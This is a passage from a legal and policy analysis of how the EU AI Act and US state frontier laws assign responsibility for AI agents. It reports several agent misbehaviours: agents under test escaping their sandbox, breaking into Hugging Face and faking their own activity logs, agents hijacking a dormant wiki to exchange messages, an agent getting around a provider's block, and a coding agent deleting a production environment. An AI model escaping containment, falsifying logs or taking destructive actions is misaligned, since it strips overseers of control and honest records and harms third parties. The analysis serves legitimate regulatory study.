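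*Mind the Gap* goes further and treats the concept of an intended purpose as a basic flaw, because a developer cannot foresee the steps an agent will take. But a developer can often foresee how an agent will be used without foreseeing those steps. Firm A could hardly have predicted that the agent would find those 60 emails, but any maker of office software knows that offices receive job applications.

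This is also the best argument that the existing text is sufficient. If a high-risk use is foreseeable, the provider has to exclude it properly or accept the high-risk duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes much the same choice for makers of general-purpose agents. They can restrict the intended purpose by contract and technical means, or they can design for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would bring. Firm A could, for example, build the agent to leave job applications unsorted and ask the manager what to do. If Firm A neither restricted the agent's purpose nor designed for those rules, it would be the provider of a high-risk system under the draft guidelines, and would clearly hold the duties in the inbox case.

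The argument depends heavily on a non-binding draft that is not entirely consistent. Like the Act, the draft defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, but it then relies on foreseeability to bring high-risk uses inside the purpose of a general-purpose system. A provider could argue in court that only its own materials count, because the Act defines purpose by them. The draft also does not cover a case where Firm A consistently excluded recruitment and built a reasonable block, but the agent got around the block without anyone asking it to. Neither company would then have chosen the high-risk purpose. Firm A would still be the provider of an ordinary agent and Firm D its deployer, but it is hard to see which of them would have the high-risk duties for those 60 applicants.

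### Behaviour that drifts

An agent can also change while doing a job its provider did plan for. Suppose Firm A sells the agent for recruitment and has carried out the conformity assessment. The agent keeps notes on how recruiters correct its rankings. Firm D's recruiter often moves up applicants who live near the warehouse, and the agent records this as a preference. After six months, applicants from the other side of the city rarely reach the shortlist, although nobody has retrained the model, rewritten the software or changed a setting.

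The Act allows for some of this drift, because its exception for changes planned in the first assessment also covers what a system learns after release. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Firm A may have planned for the agent to learn which skills a recruiter values, but not where applicants should live. In that case the drift could well be a substantial modification, and the system would then need a new conformity assessment.

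Firm D would become the provider only if it had modified the agent itself, and its recruiter just corrected some rankings, as the product invited recruiters to do. The reply that existing law is sufficient is strong here, because a provider keeps its role until somebody else takes it over. If nobody else modified the agent, Firm A still has to monitor it, correct it and assess it again. Under the EU's guide to its product rules, a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect, so a new assessment is also less burdensome than it sounds.

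The greater difficulty is noticing the drift. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. The high-risk rules require a provider to show that its system is accurate, keeps adequate logs and allows people to oversee it. Firm A could show this for the agent it tested in January, but if it cannot trace how the agent has changed since, it cannot show it for the agent Firm D is using in July. On this view, the Act does cover such agents, so nobody may lawfully sell them for high-risk work once the rules apply.

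That would be a severe result for the industry, but no court has ruled on the point. Nannini and co-authors based their conclusion on legal texts and draft technical standards, most of which were still confidential, and they did not test any agents. The conclusion also applies only to untraceable drift. If Firm A kept dated copies of the agent's notes and had the agent rank the same set of invented applicants every month, it could find the preference for local people and remove it. Nannini and co-authors advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

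An inventory would also help with changes that come from outside. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system gives each patient a risk score and another uses the score to decide when to raise an alarm. An update to the first system can make the second less reliable, even if the second is unchanged. Firm S could cause the same problem by adding a few words to its list, as could Firm M by replacing the model with a newer version. In both cases, Firm A's own software would not have changed since Firm A assessed it.

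Providers can also weaken the rule on substantial modification because, as CERRE points out, they can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. Firm A could write that the agent "adapts to the customer's hiring preferences" and then treat nearly any drift as planned. Because Firm A assesses its own product, no outsider would necessarily question that sentence before the agent went on sale. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object more generally that the Act treats robustness mostly as technical redundancy, such as backup systems, and deals poorly with objectives that shift gradually. They want the technical standards to address agents explicitly.

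Drift of this kind almost never changes who the model's provider is. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, and an agent uses no training compute when it writes notes to itself.

### Tools that are not AI systems

Firm S's tool counts words from a fixed list. It does not infer anything, so it is not an AI system under the Act, and Firm S is neither a provider nor a deployer. Yet the word count may determine which applicants the recruiter sees. If the list includes "forklift" but not "reach truck", a qualified driver who wrote "reach truck" could be ranked near the bottom.

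*Mind the Gap* argues that the danger lies in ordinary software, such as an agent's permissions and the code that runs its loop. Osmond and Jego give the example of a company that takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. They think the Act gives no clear framework for deciding who is responsible for the result.

That example seems easier than they suggest. Like the bank that builds its own credit-scoring system, the company is both provider and deployer, as long as it put the system into service under its own name. Its code and permissions are parts of that system. If the system is high-risk, the company must ensure that all of it meets the requirements, including parts that would not count as AI on their own. *AI Agents Under EU Law* takes the same approach to permissions, arguing that a provider should limit them outside the model. For example,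 an agent that only sorts email needs to read messages, but not to send or delete them.

In the European Commission's text, Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any tool "used or integrated" in it to make a written agreement. Firm A and Firm S could have signed one if Firm A had chosen the tool in advance, but the sub-agent picked it, perhaps from a public directory, a few seconds before using it. Firm A and Firm D may never have heard of Firm S. It is also doubtful whether Firm S "supplies" a tool to a company it has never dealt with.

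The provider of a high-risk system can solve this by limiting its agent to a list of approved tools. The agent would be somewhat less flexible, but a provider that cannot name the tools in its system would struggle to document the system anyway. The Act's existing text therefore works fairly well for tools in high-risk agents.

The AI Act does much less for agents that are not high-risk, because its duty to make written agreements covers only high-risk systems. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an incident in December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. A coding agent is not normally high-risk. Its provider is easy to identify and has disclosure duties under the Act, and other EU law on cybersecurity may apply, but the Act contains no general requirement to stop such an agent from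 deleting things. The EU could close this gap by adding uses to the high-risk list, without creating a new role.

### Private users

Suppose a parent asks the same agent to rank 15 applicants for a nanny job. The applicants have as much to lose as those at Firm D. But the parent's use is personal, so the parent is not a deployer. Nobody has a deployer's duty to tell the applicants about the ranking or to have a competent person supervise it.

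The July guidelines treat an activity as professional if it regularly brings a person economic benefit, or if it is part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. Choosing someone to look after one's own children seems to fall outside this definition, but a childminder who hired an assistant for a small nursery would be a deployer.

The exemption also leaves a gap, because it covers only the obligations of deployers, while Article 25 can turn any "other third-party" into a provider. If Firm A had excluded recruitment, then on a literal reading the parent could have changed the agent's purpose by using it to choose a nanny, and so become the provider of a high-risk system who must first carry out a conformity assessment. A court would probably avoid this result, since it makes little sense to spare private users the lighter duties and impose the heavier ones. The forthcoming guidelines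 could easily rule it out.

Defenders of the existing rules can point out that the exemption does not cover the company selling the system. In the guidelines' example, a family that puts deepfakes on its Christmas card does not have to label them, but the provider of the image generator must still mark the images so that software can detect them. Likewise, if Firm A allows its agent to be used for recruitment, the agent must meet the high-risk requirements whoever uses it. The parent would get an agent that had been tested for bias and could be overridden, but would have no duty to use it well. Legislators had good reason not to send inspectors into people's homes to check how they chose a nanny.

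People who use a private account at work are a more common problem. Suppose Firm D has banned the agent, but its recruiter pays for a personal subscription and uses it to rank the applicants. This is not personal use, because the recruiter is doing a job. Employees are not deployers when they act under their employer's instructions and control, but this recruiter does not. However, the guidelines also attribute any use by people acting on a professional deployer's behalf to that deployer, and the recruiter was selecting staff for Firm D. The argument that Firm D is the deployer seems stronger if it knew about the habit and kept using the rankings. If Firm D knew nothing, it never decided to use the system, and the recruiter may be the deployer.

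### Agents that must disclose for whom they act

The July guidelines contain the Commission's most specific rule on agents so far. They interpret the disclosure duty in Article 50, which has applied since August, as requiring that an agent be designed to disclose that it is artificial and to identify "the person on whose behalf" it is acting.

If Firm D's agent emails the best 20 applicants to arrange interviews, the message should make clear that it comes from an AI agent acting for Firm D. The duty belongs to Firm A, which does not know its future customers but can build the agent to insert the right name. Providers that cannot tell in advance whether their agents will deal with people must design them to identify themselves wherever such contact is reasonably likely, even when they work through a chain of other agents. Firm D's agent must also identify itself to the recruiter at key steps,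 such as when asking for approval or reporting results.

Calls between machines are exempt if their output is not meant to reach a person. The sub-agent can therefore send 200 CVs to Firm S without disclosing what it is or whom it works for. The exemption is sensible for most software, but it means that Firm S may never learn that the word counts it produces affect who gets a job. A supplier that doesn't know this has no reason to offer the written agreement that Article 25 requires.

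The disclosure rule also doesn't help applicants whom the agent ranks but never contacts. A separate rule, which starts in December 2027, requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when those systems make or help make decisions about them. The 180 applicants who receive no interview invitation may therefore learn of the agent only if Firm A's marketing materials or Firm D's instruction made the system high-risk.

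The rule clearly helps the people an agent does contact. An applicant who receives a strange message knows which company to ring without having to work out who built the agent or trained the model. But the name shows only whom the agent claims to act for, and a fraudster's agent could also give Firm D's name. Nor does the name establish whether Firm D is a deployer or has become a provider, whether anyone at Firm D authorised the message, or whether Firm A, Firm M or Firm S is at fault.

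The second disclosure also has a weaker legal basis than the first. Article 50 requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The requirement to name the person behind the agent comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If a provider's agent disclosed that it was an AI system but did not name the customer using it, the provider could argue that it had obeyed the law.

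The guidelines' status was also briefly uncertain. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved only their content on 20 July, and postponed their application until they were formally adopted in all EU languages. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, now offers translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

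Most providers will probably follow the guidelines without waiting for a court. Adding a customer's name to an email costs almost nothing, while the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). The European Commission (2026) announced with the guidelines that its enforcement powers and those of national authorities began on 2 August.

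## Who answers for agents before release or across several companies?

The EU AI Act assigns roles mostly according to whether a company has sold a product or put it to use. These roles fit poorly when a developer runs unreleased agents, or when agents from different companies cause harm together even though each works as its provider intended. The first situation arose in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company. There is less evidence about the second, and the main proposals for addressing it depend on tracing an agent to a person or company.

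### Use inside the developer

Under the EU Act, an organisation's in-house use of a system it built itself counts as "putting into service", as when a bank builds and uses its own credit-scoring system. If a laboratory in Paris trains a model and turns it into a coding agent for its own engineers, it is both provider and deployer of the agent. It has few duties, though, because coding is not a high-risk use.

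It is less clear whether the laboratory also has duties for the model, because those start only when a developer places a model on the market. The Act's explanatory text treats a developer's own model as placed on the market once it is part of a system that the developer sells or puts into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If the engineers use the agent to tidy up old files, the exception probably applies. If the agent writes most of the code for the laboratory's public chatbot, a regulator could argue that it is essential to the product.

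If the laboratory is only testing the model before release, the research exemption applies instead. It spares universities and start-ups from regulation before they release a product, but that reasoning holds only while the model stays inside the laboratory. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory in order to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

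The American state laws on frontier models apply before release. In the Illinois General Assembly's act, catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". A large developer's safety framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its precautions before using a model extensively internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks.

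California has a similar reporting duty, which the law firm O'Melveny describes as recurring. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures, and the summaries sent to the state are confidential.

The table shows how these rules apply to a developer with a new frontier model, assuming the developer is large enough for the full state duties and does the work where the relevant law applies.

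| What the developer does | EU Act | California and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model in a closed environment | The research exemption probably applies | The framework must address catastrophic risk, but the summaries may not cover tests |
| Lets its engineers use the model for coding | The model duties may not apply; the agent is an ordinary system | The framework and the confidential summaries cover this use |
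| Runs its public customer service on the model | The model probably counts as placed on the market | This is probably deployment, so the developer must also publish a transparency report |

The first row is uncertain because the Illinois law does not define "internal use". A model being tested is inside the company, but nobody is using it for work. The duty also covers "any assessment" of internal risk, so a developer that made none would have nothing to summarise. The state would then have to rely on the separate requirement to have a framework and follow it.

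From January 2027, Illinois will also require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must name the company, its main owners and three people officials can contact. The state will therefore know who is responsible before any release, but it won't learn from the statement which models the company is training or what they can do.

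### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally prevent them from carrying out attacks and confined them to an isolated environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion. About 700 agents took part, according to an outside investigation reported by Mission Local.

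According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents, which ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that it had not released.

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier laws in force at the time. It required OpenAI, as a large frontier developer, to follow its own published safety framework, send the state its summaries on internal risk, and report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

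SB 53 and the Illinois act set a high threshold for a critical safety incident. Of the four kinds they list, three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The law's exclusion for evaluations seems narrower than KQED reported. KQED said the law "expressly excludes" the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking.

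That leaves some room to disagree with Snow. The outside investigators reported in late August, after the hearing, that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which could well count as deceiving the developer. But the law also requires the deception to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes, and it is hard to say whether an attack on one company that injured nobody shows such a risk.

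This gap was partly deliberate. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and have since called for SB 53 to be stronger. A simple amendment would require developers to report whenever their models get into an outsider's systems without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. Companies can usually recognise such an event, and the state would learn of it without waiting for a more harmful one.

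Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires OpenAI, as a provider of models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents without undue delay. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, about the attack.

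OpenAI's record of reporting other incidents is uneven. It filed a report on a case from the spring in which agents took over a dormant website and used it to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when it had received that report. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

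The AI Office has since sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews article reporting that both companies had already handed over documents, which the office considered insufficient. The questions cover security, including whether models can break out of the environments they run in, as well as external evaluation and monitoring. Some lawyers think the research exemption means the Act does not cover testing.

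The lawyers' argument is strongest for the unreleased model, because it was not yet on the market and OpenAI was plainly testing it. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market when the test ran, OpenAI had duties for that model, and it would be odd if those duties stopped whenever the company tested it again. A court could apply the exemption to the unreleased model and Article 55 to GPT-5.6 Sol, although both took part in the same attack. The exemption would be much harder to overcome if a laboratory had never released anything.

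### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit; OpenAI Group PBC, a business; and "Does 1–100", a placeholder for defendants the state has not yet identified; it names no model or agent.

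The complaint's cover cites two general statutes rather than a law on AI. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring while it failed to follow its own policies. The other lets public authorities act against public nuisances, traditionally things like polluted rivers or blocked roads. Bonta argues that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the internet.

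Neither ground depends on whether OpenAI had released the models, the question that troubles lawyers in Brussels, because the suit is about how the company ran its tests. The complaint rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and knew, or should have noticed, that agents had been escaping for weeks. It adds that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

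These are allegations, and the nuisance claim may be difficult because the state will have to show that the danger extends to the public. The attack mainly harmed one company. The claim about misleading statements is more conventional, since a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but the complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information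 and a few dozen redacted messages.

### Harm from agents that each work as intended

At Hugging Face, all the agents belonged to one company. Suppose instead that agents from three companies respond to a storm that cancels hundreds of flights. A travel company's agent books three hotel rooms for each stranded customer, planning to cancel the spare ones later. A hotel chain's pricing agent mistakes the extra bookings for real demand and triples its rates. An insurer's agent refuses to pay because the new rates exceed its limit, so the bookings lapse. The customers end up sleeping in the airport while nearby hotels are half empty, although each agent has done what its provider designed and tested it to do.

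*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* examines harms of this kind. Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, wrote the policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila. It distinguishes agents that have compatible goals but fail to coordinate, agents whose goals conflict, and agents that collude against customers or competitors. The storm is mostly a failure to coordinate.

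The brief's best precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when one large sell order set off reactions among automated trading programs. Nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared for a few minutes, although no individual program malfunctioned. The second piece of evidence is weaker. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* reports that Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. Nugteren attributes the result solely to the interaction between the models. But the study's title refers to a person who combines them on purpose, and that person is an obvious culprit of a kind the flash crash lacked.

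The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks before release and, where relevant, to analyse afterwards how their systems interact with others. The code of practice for general-purpose models also lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers should evaluate. Nugteren objects that each company does this alone. The travel company can't test its agent against every hotel's pricing agent, and testing the model by itself won't reveal behaviour that appears only when another agent responds.

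Reporting divides the evidence further, because providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Each company sees only its own logs, so no authority automatically receives the whole sequence. Even someone with all the logs might struggle to find what caused a failure. Nugteren cites an experiment in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. These figures are from 2025, and better models may have improved on the automated results.

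The Commission's draft rule that treats linked systems as one doesn't help with the storm, because the three agents are under separate control and none has a high-risk purpose. The Act doesn't require any of the three companies to find out what went wrong.

### Assessing the brief's remedies

Nugteren makes nine recommendations, most of which would work through guidance and technical standards rather than a new law. Before release, providers would test how their systems behave under competitive pressure or conflicting instructions, and would document what they had not tested. Model providers would describe their models' known tendencies, while the companies that build and use the finished agents would do most of the testing because they know the setting. After release, the AI Office would help coordinate investigations across companies, and users and researchers could report suspected incidents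 themselves.

Testing an agent against a few stand-in agents seems worthwhile and fairly inexpensive. If the travel company had tried its agent against any pricing agent that reacts to demand, it would probably have seen rates climb. Such tests will miss unusual combinations, so providers should still have to monitor agents that pass. Reports from outsiders would also help, since the stranded customers were the first to know something had gone wrong.

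Joint investigation is probably the most useful proposal and the hardest to carry out. Logs from the three companies would reveal prices, customers and commercial strategies, and competitors that exchange such information may break competition law. A public authority could collect the logs and show each company only what it needs. The brief leaves the details to pilot projects and does not specify who must pay for a repair if investigators find that any one of three changes would prevent a repetition.

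The larger limitation is that the recommendations mostly refine duties for high-risk systems and the most powerful models, while the travel, pricing and insurance agents are ordinary systems. Nugteren therefore suggests that the Commission consider adding some agents to the high-risk list because of their autonomy or capabilities. The brief's criteria would be whether an agent can start tasks by itself and how sensitive its tools are, since an agent that can move money differs greatly from one that searches the web. These criteria would cover the travel company's agent if it could pay for rooms unprompted. They would also make many useful office assistants high-risk and require the full set of documents and assessments for them, so the Commission would need to set the threshold carefully.

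### Registering agents

An investigation can't begin until somebody knows whose agents were involved. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a public register to solve this problem and compares agents with companies. Someone suing a company can look up its registered address and the person authorised to receive legal papers, without tracking down the shareholders. There is no equivalent record for an agent that signs contracts for days without supervision.

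Under Hadfield's scheme, a legislature would first decide who answers for an agent, such as the user who sent it out or the developer of the underlying model. The law would then require every agent to have a durable public identity linked to that person or business in a register. Each entry would need enough detail for a claimant to know whom to sue and where to send the papers. If a legislature made agents legal persons, the register would also have to record each agent's own assets and obligations. The article does not specify who would file the entry or exactly which details it would contain.

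Companies that deal with an agent would have to check its registration, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work. Legitimate businesses would then refuse unregistered agents, and an agent that lost its registration would quickly lose most of its economic value. Businesses would therefore share the work of enforcement with the regulator.

Nugteren's brief proposes a more technical approach, in which agents would carry verifiable identifiers so that other systems and investigators could establish which agents took part in an interaction. Outside bodies might also certify an agent's tools, level of autonomy and data handling. The identifiers need not be linked to a public register, but they work best when they are.

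Suppose the hotel chain's purchasing agent orders 10,000 towels and the chain then refuses to pay. The linen supplier's system has recorded the agent's identifier with the order, so the supplier can look it up in the register, find the chain's legal name and address, and send a claim. If the chain denies that the agent was its own, the supplier can compare its record with logs from the company that hosts the agent. The chain would use its internal records to find the employee who gave the instruction, which the supplier may never need to know. The EU's rule that agents should disclose whom they act for would give the supplier a name, which it could then check against a register.

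In the storm, identifiers would show which three companies' agents had dealt with one another, but not which company should have behaved differently. They would have helped even less at Hugging Face, because an intruder can act before its victim checks its registration. Hadfield's scheme is meant mainly for commercial dealings, and the accompanying but separate proposal to register frontier models would apply to developers seeking to deploy a model. Neither would clearly have covered an unreleased model under test.

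### Cost, copies, open models and privacy

Registration could become very expensive if every copy of an agent needed its own entry. The office agent in the earlier example created a sub-agent for a single task, and a large company might create thousands a day. A workable law would require businesses to register themselves and perhaps each product, and let them issue identifiers to individual copies automatically. It could also limit the duty to check agents against the register. A supplier can reasonably check an agent that orders 10,000 towels, but a website should not have to check one before showing it the opening hours.

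Copying is a problem because an agent can be duplicated along with its identifier. A digital signature makes the identifier hard to forge, since an impostor would need the secret key behind it. But a thief who copied the whole agent might get the key too, and two identical agents could then act under one name. Keys that expire after a few hours would limit the damage, and a separate identifier for each copy would help investigators tell them apart. These measures depend on the registered company protecting its keys and keeping honest logs. Agents at OpenAI faked their logs, which suggests that logs should be stored where the agent can't change them.

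Anyone can build an agent from an open-weight model and leave out the identifier, so a duty on the model's original developer alone would fail. A duty on the agent's operator would still apply, and the requirement for businesses to check for identifiers would give the operator a reason to comply. These rules would not stop someone who wants to commit fraud or who lets an agent pose as a human on an ordinary website. To exclude such agents reliably, websites would have to ask human visitors for proof of identity too.

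That would greatly reduce privacy, and even honest registration has risks. If a patient's agent compares abortion clinics or a worker's agent contacts an employment lawyer, a permanent public identifier could let strangers connect those enquiries to a name. Registration could instead work like car number plates, which anyone can read but only certain people can trace to an owner. For private users, the public entry could name the company that supplies the agent, and that company could keep the customer's identity private unless a court ordered its release. A claimant would need one more step to reach the user, and the law would have to protect the supplier's sensitive record of which agents belonged to whom.

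## What can a regulator do to a company, and what to a system?

A public authority can order a company to change an AI system or take it off the market, and it can fine the company. Both measures apply to a person or company, but a fine can leave a dangerous product on sale. The EU's AI Act allows both orders and fines. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on fines, and none expressly lets the state stop a model.

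### Correcting, withdrawing and recalling a system

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks toys and electrical goods after they go on sale. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, as summarised in the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority evaluates a system that presents a risk. If the system doesn't comply with the Act, the authority requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system in its own country, and it notifies the other member states.

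Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall applies to the copies customers already have. The Act defines recall as any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. Suppose the software firm's hiring tool gives recruiters no way to restore a rejected applicant. The authority could make the firm add one, stop selling the tool, or switch it off for the supermarket and every other customer. A recall could take minutes if the tool runs on the firm's own servers.

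An authority can also take a safe system off the market. The European Commission's *Article 83* covers formal failings in high-risk systems, such as a missing CE marking, registration or set of technical documents. The authority gives the provider time to fix these, and if the provider doesn't, it must restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, Article 82 lets the authority require the operator to remove the danger.

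Until the high-risk rules apply, authorities can use these powers mainly against banned practices and breaches of the disclosure rules.

### The Commission's powers over models

The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, lists the powers that began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), request changes (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

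*Article 93* lets the European Commission make three kinds of request to a model's provider. It can ask the provider to comply with its basic duties, such as documentation; to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk; or to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a request.

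The EU can order a provider to stop supplying a model in Europe. Oddly, the law requires a prior evaluation only for the milder measure of reducing a risk. A withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably expect strong evidence before upholding it.

These powers suit released models. A laboratory that is still training a model, or using it only internally, has nothing on the market to withdraw, and Article 93 does not clearly let the Commission halt a training run.

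### What a fine could cost

The Act sets most maximum fines as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The last column shows these maximums for a firm with a turnover of €2 billion.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Firm with €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, Article 99(3) | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
| Most duties of providers, deployers and other operators, Article 99(4) | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
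| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities, Article 99(5) | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, Article 101 | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |

If the software firm had that turnover and sold its hiring tool in 2028 without adequate means of human oversight, it would breach its duties under Article 16. The maximum fine would be €60 million, because 3% of €2 billion is more than €15 million. The actual fine could be much lower, because the authority has to consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the firm cooperated.

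Small and medium-sized firms face a maximum fine of the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000 for the same breach. The 2026 amendments extended this relief to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, but not for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore pay up to €3 million for poor oversight and up to €35 million for a banned practice. Article 101 has no such relief for model makers. Each member state also decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so a city's housing office might not be fined for conduct that would cost a private landlord millions.

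### Who enforces the AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some systems, national authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that EU institutions use.

National enforcement is behind schedule. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would act as their single point of contact, but 高 reports from a European Parliament briefing that only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026.

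The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains the July amendments, changed which systems the AI Office supervises. The Office already had a role where one provider had developed both a model and a system built on it. The amendments made the Office exclusively responsible for such systems, and extended the rule to cases where the model and the system have different developers within the same undertaking, which in EU law roughly means a group of companies under common control. They also made the Office responsible for systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

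Two hiring tools with identical features can now have different supervisors. The AI Office supervises a tool that an AI laboratory builds on its own model, while a national authority supervises one that a software firm builds on a model rented from another company. If that company bought the software firm, supervision would presumably pass to the AI Office without any change to the tool.

The amendments moved supervision from the product towards the company, in that ownership now often decides which authority is responsible. The requirements for the tool are the same under either authority. The product still matters for the exceptions, which leave national authorities in charge of AI in regulated products such as lifts, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, and of some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

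The change makes sense for faults that could lie in either the model or the software around it, since one authority can examine both. But it also gives the provider and its customer different supervisors, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If the supermarket bought the laboratory's hiring tool, the Office would examine whether recruiters could override it, while a national authority would examine whether the supermarket had trained them to do so. A national authority that suspects the laboratory can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

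The amendments give the AI Office detailed powers over companies whose systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs them. They can order a company to give access to its system, explain it and preserve data. The company can also offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding and close the case in return.

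These companies can also be fined for more kinds of breach, because the Office can apply the 3% maximum to any provision that has no heavier penalty, including those that Article 99(4) does not list. One unlisted provision is the duty to support staff's AI literacy. For other companies, the penalty for neglecting that duty depends on national law.

If a company ignores an order, the Office can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is about €274,000 a day, which would reach €60 million in roughly seven months. Article 101 provides no daily penalty for models.

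### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws direct their penalties at large frontier developers, which are companies that meet the tests for both training compute and revenue.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
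| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Express power to stop or recall a model | None | None | None |

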